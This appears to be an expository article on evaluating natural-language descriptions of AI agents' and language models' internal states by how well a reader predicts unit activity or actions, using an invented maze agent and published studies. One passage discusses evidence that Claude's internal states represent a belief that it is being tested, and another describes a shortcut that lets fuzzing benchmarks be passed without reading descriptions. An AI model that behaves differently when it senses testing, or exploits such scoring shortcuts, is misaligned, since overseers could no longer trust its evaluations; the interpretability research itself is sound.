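# Scoring descriptions of an AI agent's internal states by what a reader can predict from them

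## The test and its parts

A description of an AI agent's internal state is an account, in ordinary language, of what some of the numbers inside the agent stand for. One way to score a description is to give it to a reader, either a person or a language model, and measure how well the reader then predicts the agent's next action or the activity of one of its internal components. The test is fairly easy to run, but it is harder to work out how much credit the description deserves for a good score, because a reader can also predict correctly by using common sense or guessing the usual outcome, and some descriptions give away the answer.

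An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The numbers it computes between observing and acting are its internal state, also called its latent state or latents. A unit is one component of the state whose activity researchers can record, such as a single artificial neuron. A unit "fires" when its activity rises above a threshold, often zero.

Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts how their surroundings will change. In DreamerV3, a well-known design of this kind, the agent predicts its future latent states from its earlier ones and its actions, and it learns how to act from these imagined sequences instead of from images (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). The DreamerV3 models in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) have a state of 1,536 numbers, of which 512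 form a running memory and 1,024 encode a set of discrete random variables. People can't recognize a ball or a corridor by looking at these numbers.

An agent's internal activity often still contains information about its environment. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted probes (simple formulas that read one quantity off the internal activity) to two world models of Atari games. In Pong, linear probes accounted for about 97% of the variation in the ball's position. In Breakout, they accounted for 81% to 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and under 60% in its vertical position. But a probe measures only a quantity that someone thought to look for, and Zhang knew in advance that the games had a ball.

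### Why people put states into words, and why the words may be false

Free text is appealing largely because it can mention something nobody asked about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, where an early version of the company's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The researchers used a second model to turn Claude's internal states into text, and the text kept mentioning Russian well before Claude wrote any. This led them to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

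Another, more general motive comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which points out that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail, so people want an explanation whose reasoning they can check. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for agents that share an environment with people.

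A description can read well and be wrong. The training that produced the Claude descriptions rewarded text from which another model could rebuild the original numbers, whether or not the text was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training went on. In one example from Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of a state from a couplet about a rabbit quotes "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the prompt, which contained no mention of a jacket. Anyone can catch that kind of error by rereading the prompt. A false claim about what the model was planning is much harder to catch, because there is no transcript to check it against.

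Some errors come from what the describer learned in training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught one language model facts about made-up people, then had it describe the internal states of another model that had never encountered those people. With one of the two description methods, the describer produced the facts it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the states could not have contained them.

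*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms "plausible" for an explanation that matches what a person would say and "faithful" for one that supports what the model really did. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A and the model answers B. A fluent argument for A would compare well with a human-written explanation, but it wouldn't explain why the model answered B. Resemblance to human explanations is therefore a poor check, and the usual alternative is to test what a reader can predict from the description.

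### An invented maze agent and the five parts of the test

This example uses an invented agent and invented numbers. The agent walks through mazes in which it has to pick up a key and carry it to a door. A recording of 20 episodes, each a single run through a maze, contains the agent's observation, internal state and action at each of 1,000 steps. One unit in the state fires on 50 steps. The agent holds the key on 200 steps, including all 50 on which the unit fires.

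| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the key | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Agent does not hold the key | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent moves forward on 700 of the 1,000 steps, or 70%, and does something else on the rest. The true rule for the unit is that it fires when the agent holds the key and sees the door. (With a real agent nobody would know the rule. The example includes it so that there is a fact for descriptions to get right or wrong.)

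A describer who looks only at the 50 steps on which the unit fires will see that the agent has the key every time, and could easily write, "This unit fires when the agent holds the key." That description fits every firing but is false, because on 150 other steps the agent has the key while the door is out of view, and the unit does not fire.

To test that sentence, an experimenter needs a recorded state, a description of it, a reader, something for the reader to predict, and a score.

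The experimenter has to choose what to record as the agent's state. For DreamerV3, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* records the probabilities of the random variables but not the values the model drew from them. Real states are also large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a maze agent whose network maps images to actions without a world model. A single layer about halfway through that network holds 32,768 numbers. Any description covers only a small part of such a state, so the experimenter has to specify which part.

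The description's wording matters, and so does the evidence the describer had. In the maze example, the describer saw the unit's activity. The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses only observations and actions. It fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour, and a language model then writes an explanation based on the tree. Such text may be very useful, but its writer never had access to the internal state. On wording, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of one large set of machine-written neuron descriptions. They ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just pizza ingredients. Even the true rule in the maze is unclear about whether the agent "sees" a door when one corner of it is in view.

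The reader sees the description and a case, such as what the agent observed at step 412, and must predict the outcome. The prediction also depends on how the reader interprets vague phrases and on what the reader already believes about mazes and keys.

The reader can be asked to predict either the unit's activity at that step or the agent's action. A reader with the true rule could predict the unit's activity perfectly and still have to guess whether the agent moves forward, since the rule contains nothing about movement. The reader might sensibly infer that an agent with a key and a door in sight will probably walk towards the door, but part of that inference comes from the reader's own assumptions about the agent.

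The score measures how well the predictions match the recording. It can be the share of correct answers, or a correlation when the reader predicts how strongly a unit fires. A score means little unless it is compared with the same reader's score on the same cases without the description. For example, a reader who knows nothing about this agent will be right on 70% of steps by always answering "forward".

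### From human subjects to language models

The test began as an experiment on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed several ways to evaluate explanations with human subjects on simplified tasks, which are cheaper than, for example, having doctors make real diagnoses. In one of these, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The person therefore earns credit for predicting the model's mistakes, and knowing the right answer to the underlying question helps only when the model also gets it right.

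People are slow and expensive, though. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that the human subjects in an earlier study of this type, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), learned from only 16 or 32 examples, and that many of the differences between explanation methods in that study were statistically insignificant as a result. Pruthi and colleagues treat explanation as communication from a teacher to a student, either of whom may be a person or a model. When the student is a model, it can learn from thousands of examples. To illustrate how they value explanations, they describe an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions along with the committee's comments on them. The comments are worth however much they improve the applicant's predictions of new decisions, so a comment like "We received far too many applications" would be worth nothing.

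In 2020, Hase and colleagues also used a language model in place of the reader, to predict the outputs of models that answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They checked the substitution with two experiments on human subjects. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons instead. They had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, and then predict the neuron's activity from that description. According to OpenAI, where they did the work, this covered all 307,200 neurons, far more than any panel of human readers could cover. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 that scored 0.8 or higher.

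### Three claims that a good score might support

Someone could take a high score as evidence that the description helps a reader make predictions, that it reports something true about the internal state, or that the state it describes drives the agent's behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The test directly measures how much a description helps a reader predict the agent's behavior, and a description can help without any connection to the agent's internals. The real maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues is an example. In training, its goal, a piece of cheese, was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the old corner. A statistical model that used only three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4%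 accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always answering "cheese". So a description like "it goes for the cheese when the cheese is close" would probably help a reader, and someone could write it without examining the network.

The stronger claim that the description reports something true about the state also requires the unit to fire where the description implies it does and stay silent elsewhere. Huang and colleagues checked this for 300 neurons in GPT-2, a language model, whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, at the very top of the range. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fell under their descriptions, and only half of the inputs that made them fire fell under those descriptions.

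Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to single out a state and still misdescribe what the state does. They question Anthropic's evidence that certain states of Claude represent a belief that it is being tested. The descriptions mention testing more often when prompts look like tests and less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. A description of the maze agent could have the same problem. If the door was in a blue room in all 20 episodes, and the agent saw it only from inside that room, then "holds the key and is in the blue room" might fit the recording as well as the true rule does, but it would fail in a maze where the door is in a green room.

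The remaining claim is that the state drives behaviour. A unit's firing pattern reveals little about this. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences. To tell these apart, someone has to change the state and see what happens. Huang and colleagues did this by replacing neurons' values with the values those neurons had taken on other inputs. On most tasks, the neurons they chose for their high-scoring descriptions affected the model's output about as much as randomly chosen neurons.

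Other systems have given more encouraging results, though without any descriptions in words. Mini and colleagues identified 11 groups of units in their maze agent that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of those groups with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely action at the decisive square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to send the agent towards the matching part of the maze. In one of Zhang's Atari world models, larger pushes along the direction that encodes the ball's position produced larger changes in the model's predictions. I think this evidence is weaker, and at most suggestive, because the measure captures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved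 the right way.

In the invented maze agent, the unit may help steer the agent through the door, or nothing later in the network may use the unit. The 1,000 recorded steps don't show which is true, because nobody changed the unit's value on any of them.

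## Scoring a description by predicted unit activations

A description of a unit usually claims when the unit fires, so the most direct test is to have a reader predict the unit's activity. Most tests of this kind follow the procedure that Bills and colleagues published in May 2023. They worked on GPT-2 XL, a language model that continues text and does not act in an environment. The procedure carries over to agents fairly well, though some steps need changing when the input is a picture or a series of moves.

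### The procedure step by step

GPT-2 XL breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons takes a new value at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data through it, each 64 tokens long, and stored every neuron's activity at every token. This produced almost 4 million values per neuron.

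For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single activation values and showed them to GPT-4, the describer. Each line contained a token, a tab and the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0 and the neuron's maximum scaled to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted version of this prompt, in which every description begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". This wording limits the description to a single theme in the input, so it doesn't suit a neuron that mostly prepares a certain kind of output.

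GPT-4 also served as the reader. It received the description and some excerpts that the describer had not seen, usually a mix of strongly activating and random ones, and predicted the neuron's activity at each token. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that five to ten new excerpts were used per neuron. The excerpts have to be new because a description that just lists words from the describer's own five excerpts would predict the neuron's activity on those five very well.

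It is easy to let the examples shown to the describer overlap with the test examples. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in delphi, an open-source toolkit for describing and scoring units. Delphi resets its random number generator to the same seed before picking each set, so the describer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every unit.

### Reading a prediction off the token probabilities

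In the original procedure, the experimenter takes the reader's predictions from its token probabilities instead of having it write them out. The prompt contains the test excerpt in the token-and-activity format, with the word "unknown" in place of each activity. The reader is a language model, so it assigns probabilities to possible tokens at every position in a text, including positions that are already filled. At each "unknown", the experimenter records the probability the model gave to each number from "0" to "10". The prediction is the expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities.

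Suppose that at one token the reader gives probability 0.48 to "0", 0.24 to "5" and 0.08 to "10", and spreads the other 0.20 over tokens that aren't numbers. The experimenter drops the non-numbers and divides the rest by 0.80, which leaves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The predicted activation is the expected value, 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5. If the reader had written only its most probable number, the prediction would have been 0, and the experimenter would not have learned that the reader gave a 40% chance to an activation above 0.

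One prompt is enough for a whole excerpt, because the reader generates no text. But the method needs access to the probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Lee and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their reader instead. The alternatives are to send a separate prompt for each token, which is much slower, or to ask the reader for the numbers directly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has its reader, Gemini Flash, write out a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

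The reader also learns from the prompt that most activations will be 0. This helps the reader get the scale right, but it also means that a reader with a useless description already knows the most common outcome.

### Correlating predicted and real activity

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activities $a_i$ and the predicted activities $p_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

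Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all test excerpts. A score of 1 means that the predictions increase exactly linearly with the real values, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to fall as the real values rise.

In the example of the invented maze agent, steps replace tokens. The description "This unit fires when the agent holds the key" is false because the unit fires only when the agent holds the key and sees the door. The ten test steps come from different episodes, and the unit's activity is now measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

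| Step | What is happening | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | No key | 0 each | 0 each |
| 6 | Key in hand, door out of view | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | No key | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Key in hand, door far away | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | Key in hand, door nearer | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | Key in hand, agent at the door | 10 | 10 |

The real values average 2 and the predicted values 2.5. Each of the six steps without the key adds (−2) × (−2.5) = 5 to the top of the fraction, for a total of 30. Step 6, the false alarm, subtracts 5. Steps 8, 9 and 10 add 5, 10 and 60, which brings the total to 100. The squared differences from the average sum to 112 for the real values and 112.5 for the predictions, so r is 100 divided by the square root of 112 × 112.5, or about 0.89.

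That is a very good score for a false description. Much of it comes from step 10, where the reader guessed that the unit would be most active just as the agent was about to use the key, though nothing in the description implies this. If the reader had predicted 5 there, as on the other steps with the key, r would have been 0.73. If the reader had instead avoided the false alarm at step 6, as the true rule would, r would have been 0.99. Also, only one of the ten steps exposes the error. Over the full recording of 1,000 steps, with the unit counted as on or off, a reader who predicted activity whenever the agent held the key would score about 0.46.

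Multiplying all the predictions by three, or adding two to each, leaves r unchanged, as Chen proves. This is convenient because the reader can use a 0 to 10 scale without knowing the unit's actual range. But a reader can also be wrong about the overall level everywhere and still score 1. Stretching the scale unevenly, for example by squaring every prediction, generally does change r. If the reader gives the same prediction at every step, the denominator is zero, so r is undefined.

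Pooling all the excerpts into one sum lets a reader get a fair correlation by knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which word in them activates the neuron. Chen measured this on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons by using each excerpt's true average activity as the prediction for every token in it. These predictions scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. No real reader has the true averages, so GPT-4 couldn't have used this strategy, but the result means that a pooled score of about 0.2, taken alone, is weak evidence that the reader can find the right token.

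### What the 2023 study found

Chen's average of 0.160 fairly summarizes how the original descriptions scored. Lee and colleagues got about 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and their weaker reader made the predictions. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Well under one percent of the neurons reached 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those that did "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons mainly in the early layers.

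Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same procedure on a different kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning. For the first five features in their list, from an early layer of a language model, the scores ran from −0.11 to 0.57. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. The vaguest description scored lowest, as one would hope. The description of legal terms may have scored low because it is wrong, or because it has the right topic but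 doesn't tell the reader which words in a legal passage activate the feature.

Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write and evaluate descriptions. OpenAI reports that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Cunningham and colleagues, describing the same study, call GPT-4's descriptions "very close to the average quality" of human ones based on similar data. Both accounts can be true if the gap was small. In that case, the low scores can't be mainly due to GPT-4 missing what a person would have noticed. OpenAI suggests another cause, which is that some neurons behave in ways no short text can capture.

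OpenAI raised the scores somewhat by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The format of the evidence also mattered for weaker describers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt and a list of the words in it that activated the neuron most, GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

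Researchers were still using the same correlation in 2026, with more elaborate descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave each neuron several descriptions, between about two and six on average, and had a language model repeatedly rewrite them based on their scores. The average scores for neurons from three newer language models were between 0.39 and 0.66. Comparing these with 0.16 isn't fair, because each description has to account for only one group of strongly activating passages, and the descriptions are rewritten specifically to raise the score.

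### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token, which researchers call simulation, takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) wanted to score millions of sparse-autoencoder features, so in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* they replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. Such a feature is inactive almost everywhere, so a reader mostly has to predict whether it fires at all. They argue that a good description should let a reader separate the passages where the feature fires from those where it doesn't.

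In detection, the reader sees the description and a whole passage and judges whether the passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, the reader sees the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the unit activates on those tokens.

With Llama 70B as the reader and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs about $3,600 with one prompt per passage and $18,700 with one prompt per token. EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

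Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and don't seem to be worse on the whole. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages on which the features fired, and compared the resulting ranking with each method's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But because people rated the descriptions only on passages where the feature fired, their ratings would not reveal a description that also fits many passages where the feature doesn't fire.

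Detection does not test where in an episode the unit fires. In the maze, an episode in which the agent fetches the key and reaches the door contains at least one step where the unit fires, so a reader with the false description would say yes to that episode and be right. Fuzzing does test location, but a description can pass if it names the right tokens and ignores the context they need, especially if the tokens are common. Fuzzing would expose the false maze description only when the marks fall on steps where the agent has the key and the door is out of view, which make up 150 of the 950 silent steps, about 16%. Neither method tests how strongly the unit fires, so the real values 4, 6 and 10 on the last three steps of the example would all count as yes.

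The marks in fuzzing create another problem, because a program may place them in a way that reveals the answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of such features. The passages on which a feature fires are mostly 17 tokens long with the strongest token exactly in the middle, and that token is almost always marked. In the passages on which the feature doesn't fire, the middle token is almost never marked. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, so guessing gives 0.5.) Language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838.

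Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The result doesn't depend heavily on the reconstruction, since a rule that counts the marks and ignores their positions reached 0.969. It is less clear whether the language models used either shortcut. They rarely gave the middle-token rule's answer on the few items where it is wrong (16 for each model), and the evidence on counting is mixed. A high fuzzing score on these passages is still poor evidence for a description, because a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Detection avoids this problem because its passages have no marks.

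### Readers for images

Most agents take images as input, so the reader has to judge what is in an image. For a long time, researchers mainly showed people the images that activated a unit most strongly and asked whether the description fitted. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this test ignores how well the description fits all the other images. The same omission led the describer in the maze example to "holds the key".

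Oikarinen and Weng brought simulation to image classifiers in 2024. Their reader is SigLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text matches an image. One part of SigLIP turns the text $c$ into a list of numbers $E_T(c)$, and another turns the image $x$ into a list $E_I(x)$ of the same length. The product of the two lists is large when they match. Oikarinen and Weng convert it into a probability that the concept is present:

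$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a\,E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + a\,b\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They chose the constants $a$ and $b$ to make the probabilities match human labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as closely as possible.

For a description that names one concept, this probability is the predicted activity. Oikarinen and Weng also wrote descriptions that are weighted sums of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For these, the reader adds up the weighted probabilities. They then correlated predictions with real activity on 10,000 images that they hadn't used to write the descriptions. The computation is manageable because SigLIP needs to process each image only once, however many descriptions there are to score.

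For units near the end of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, three earlier description methods averaged between 0.09 and 0.19. The weighted sums averaged 0.29 when the concepts came from the dataset's own labels and 0.38 when another SigLIP model chose them. One unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, so a short phrase based on its top images misses the dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same scoring to descriptions that combine concepts with logical rules, again on 10,000 images.

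Oikarinen and Weng insist that the describer and the reader should be different models. If both misinterpret a word in the same way, the reader will make good predictions from a description that would mislead a person. Using two different SigLIP models, as they did, only partly guards against this. They concede that some of the advantage over the dataset's labels may come from the two models associating similar images with a concept. The advantage remained when they switched to a reader from another model family.

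The SigLIP reader gives one number per image, so it can't test a claim about where in the image a unit responds. Xu and colleagues needed to test such claims for LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA cuts an image into patches and treats each patch much like a word, so a neuron has a separate value for every patch. They first tried GPT-4o as the reader, but it was too poor at telling which patch was where. They then used Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines the object matching a phrase. For a neuron described as responding to lamps, every patch inside the outline of a lamp gets a predicted activity of 1 and every other patch gets 0.

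The correlation over patches averaged 0.160 for neurons that respond mainly to images. Neurons that respond mainly to text averaged 0.240 with GPT-4o as the reader, and neurons that respond to both averaged 0.235. All three averages come from images and captions that activate the neuron strongly. The reader could account for part of the lower score on images, because an outline can't show degrees of activity and the program can only outline things that a phrase picks out. It would probably fail on "the cup that someone is about to pick up."

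Image readers are also used to check other kinds of test. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) had a language model propose labels for units in image models, generated pictures of each label, and kept the labels whose pictures activated the unit most. The main benchmark for such labels also uses generated pictures, and measures how reliably they activate the unit more than control images do. LINE scored 0.95 on it, where 0.5 is chance. A method that searches with generated pictures might have an unfair advantage on a test that uses them, so Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the SigLIP correlation on real photographs. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047.

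Both numbers can be right, because a picture of the label may nearly always activate the unit while the label accounts for very little of the variation in the unit's activation across thousands of ordinary photographs. The correlation also depends on details of the reader. CLIP-Dissect, one of the older methods in the comparison, averaged 0.033 on ResNet-50 here and 0.187 in Oikarinen and Weng's test. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe using SigLIP's similarity values, while Oikarinen and Weng used calibrated probabilities. Converting between the two stretches the scale unevenly, which may explain part of the difference.

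### From single images to trajectories

The units scored so far were all in language, image or vision-language models. None of these systems was choosing actions over time, and an agent's latents raise some difficulties that theirs don't.

The most obvious difficulty is memory. A SigLIP reader sees one frame, but a unit in a DreamerV3-style agent can depend on frames from long before. If the maze's picture doesn't show what the agent is carrying, no reader can tell from the current frame whether it has the key, and even a correct description of a unit that tracks the key would score badly. The reader also needs the earlier frames or a written log of them. A log with entries like "key: yes, door in view: no" would let a language model predict the unit's activations much as GPT-4 did for GPT-2. But someone has to decide what goes into the log, and the reader can't apply a description that mentions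 anything left out.

The score also depends on whether the reader sees later text. GPT-4 read from left to right and predicted each token's activity from the text up to that point, while Chen's main reader, a commercial model called Jev, saw the whole excerpt. Hiding the later text from Jev on 100 GPT-2 XL neurons lowered its average score only from 0.185 to 0.182. In a trajectory, the later steps include the agent's own moves, so they could easily reveal more about the earlier ones. For example, a reader who sees the agent walk through a door at step 413 hardly needs a description to infer that the door was in view at step 412.

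Finally, the 0 to 10 scale turns every negative value into 0. This loses little information for many neurons in language models, but a number in an agent's memory might be positive when the door is to the left and negative when it is to the right. The describer would then see only 0 whenever the door is to the right, and a description that mentions only the left could score perfectly.

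## Scoring a description by predicted actions

Another test is to have the reader predict the agent's actions, since people usually want a description of an agent to know what it will do. Actions are easy to record without looking inside the agent, so most descriptions that researchers have scored this way come from observed behaviour, and only a few from internal states.

### What to ask the reader

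Suppose the description of the maze agent's state at step 412 is "the agent has the key and is heading for the door." The experimenter could ask a reader to predict the agent's action at step 412, its actions over the next twenty steps, or what it would do if the door were moved to the other side of the room. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits *Evaluating Explainable AI* with distinguishing the last kind of question, called counterfactual simulation, from forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, the output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input.

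Counterfactual questions, like what the agent would do if the door were moved, don't suit every description of an internal state. Moving the door also changes the agent's state, so a description of the old state helps predict the new action only if it contains something general, such as "the agent walks to the door whenever it has the key." In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, readers can reply that the explanation doesn't settle the new case. The study measures an explanation's generality (whether it also reveals how the model handles unseen inputs) and its precision (whether the reader's inferences match what the model does).

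Some experimenters test what people have learned about an agent over a whole session. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied explanations that showed situations in which an agent would have acted differently, then predicted its action in 10 test states without the explanations in front of them. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants predicted how two robots would act in grid worlds they hadn't seen. The researchers disguised how the worlds looked, presumably so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about taxis and skateboards.

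Predictions of longer stretches of behaviour are harder to score, but the experimenter can turn them into a matching task. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model summarize an agent's behaviour from written logs of what it observed and did. Of the 192 participants, some read these summaries and the rest watched video summaries. For each of three summaries, participants then watched three videos of about 20 seconds each and picked the agent the summary described. Both groups did better than guessing for all three summaries, with no significant difference between them. But one distinctive phrase could be enough to pick the right video, especially when one of the agents moves at random, so a correct match doesn't mean the rest of the summary is true.

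The experimenter also has to decide whether to score the exact action or the reason for it. An agent may turn left to fetch the key or to explore a new room, and a reader who predicts the turn for the wrong reason still gets full marks for the action. Scoring the reason requires knowing the agent's real aim, which is rarely possible with a trained network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked people for a different kind of reason, which was what in the surroundings had caused an agent to fail. The agent had an extra world model that ran backwards and generated an earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen the action the person expected. Seeing these situations significantly improved participants' answers, but the situations were not descriptions of latents.

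The score depends on what the describer and the reader see. Yang and colleagues hid the agent's action from the model that wrote the explanations, so that the model couldn't simply restate the action. In a StarCraft combat task, GPT-4o then inferred the right action from 76.4% of the explanations, and from 74.3% when the researchers masked any action that the text named outright. But an explainer that doesn't know the action has to predict it from the preceding states, actions and rewards, so the score partly measures how well the explainer guesses. Yang and colleagues mainly compare their explainer with others, which scored between 45.5% and 72.2%, and not with GPT-4o's guesses without an explanation.

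### States where two strategies agree now and diverge next

Imagine two maze agents. One fetches the key as soon as it sees it, and the other looks into every room first. Both are in a corridor that leads to a junction, with the key to the right and an unexplored room to the left. Both walk forward to the junction, where the first turns right and the second turns left.

The step in the corridor is an informative test case because both agents walk forward there but act differently on the next step. The current action doesn't reveal the strategy, so a describer who knows nothing else about the agent has to guess it, and a reader given the wrong strategy will predict the wrong next action. On most other steps, the two agents do the same thing both now and next. If their next actions match on 90 of 100 test steps, a reader who mistakes one agent for the other still scores 90%.

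*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a way to find states where two agents would act differently. The experimenter runs one agent and, in every state it reaches, checks which action the other would have chosen. A state where the choices differ is a disagreement state. The agents then swap roles, since each may reach states that the other never visits. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) adds a step. Both agents continue from the disagreement state for a fixed number of moves, and the experimenter records where each ends up. This helps distinguish a real difference in aims from two routes to the same place.

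Both methods were designed to show people how two agents differ. An experimenter could get test cases for descriptions by taking the step just before each disagreement, provided the agents still agree there. This requires a second agent, so an experimenter with only one trained agent has to think of a plausible alternative strategy and program it.

### Rescue and search in a grid of 20 rooms

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* reports the most detailed test of this kind on agents. Two agents, a medic and an engineer, move through 20 rooms, some of which contain victims or rubble. The engineer can clear rubble, which may hide a victim, and the medic can rescue victims. Under the Rescue behaviour, they clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under Fixed, they ignore everything and move in a set pattern.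 When a model was the reader, the agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew each agent's real aim.

To produce descriptions, the researchers trained decision trees to copy the agent's choices. A decision tree picks an action by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. The trees chose the same action as the agent between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the role and behaviour, and the system wrote descriptions only for steps where the tree and the agent agreed. For each of these steps, the researchers turned the questions and answers that led to the action into plain sentences, which GPT-4 used to explain the action.

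They compared this with two other kinds of description. GPT-4 wrote one kind from the current observation, the action and a sample of the agent's past observations and actions. It wrote the other from only the current observation and action, with no other information about how this agent behaves. After each description, GPT-4 was then prompted to predict the agent's next action.

The researchers sorted the test steps into three groups. On some, the agent was heading for a goal that it would not reach on the next step, and on others it was about to reach one. The ambiguous steps were like the corridor in the maze, with Rescue and Search agreeing on the current action and diverging on the next. A domain expert graded 20 cases for each combination of behaviour, step type and description method. These are the results for the ambiguous steps:

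| GPT-4 wrote the description from | Rescue: action right | Rescue: reason right | Search: action right | Search: reason right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree rules | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Samples of past behaviour | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No behavioural information | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

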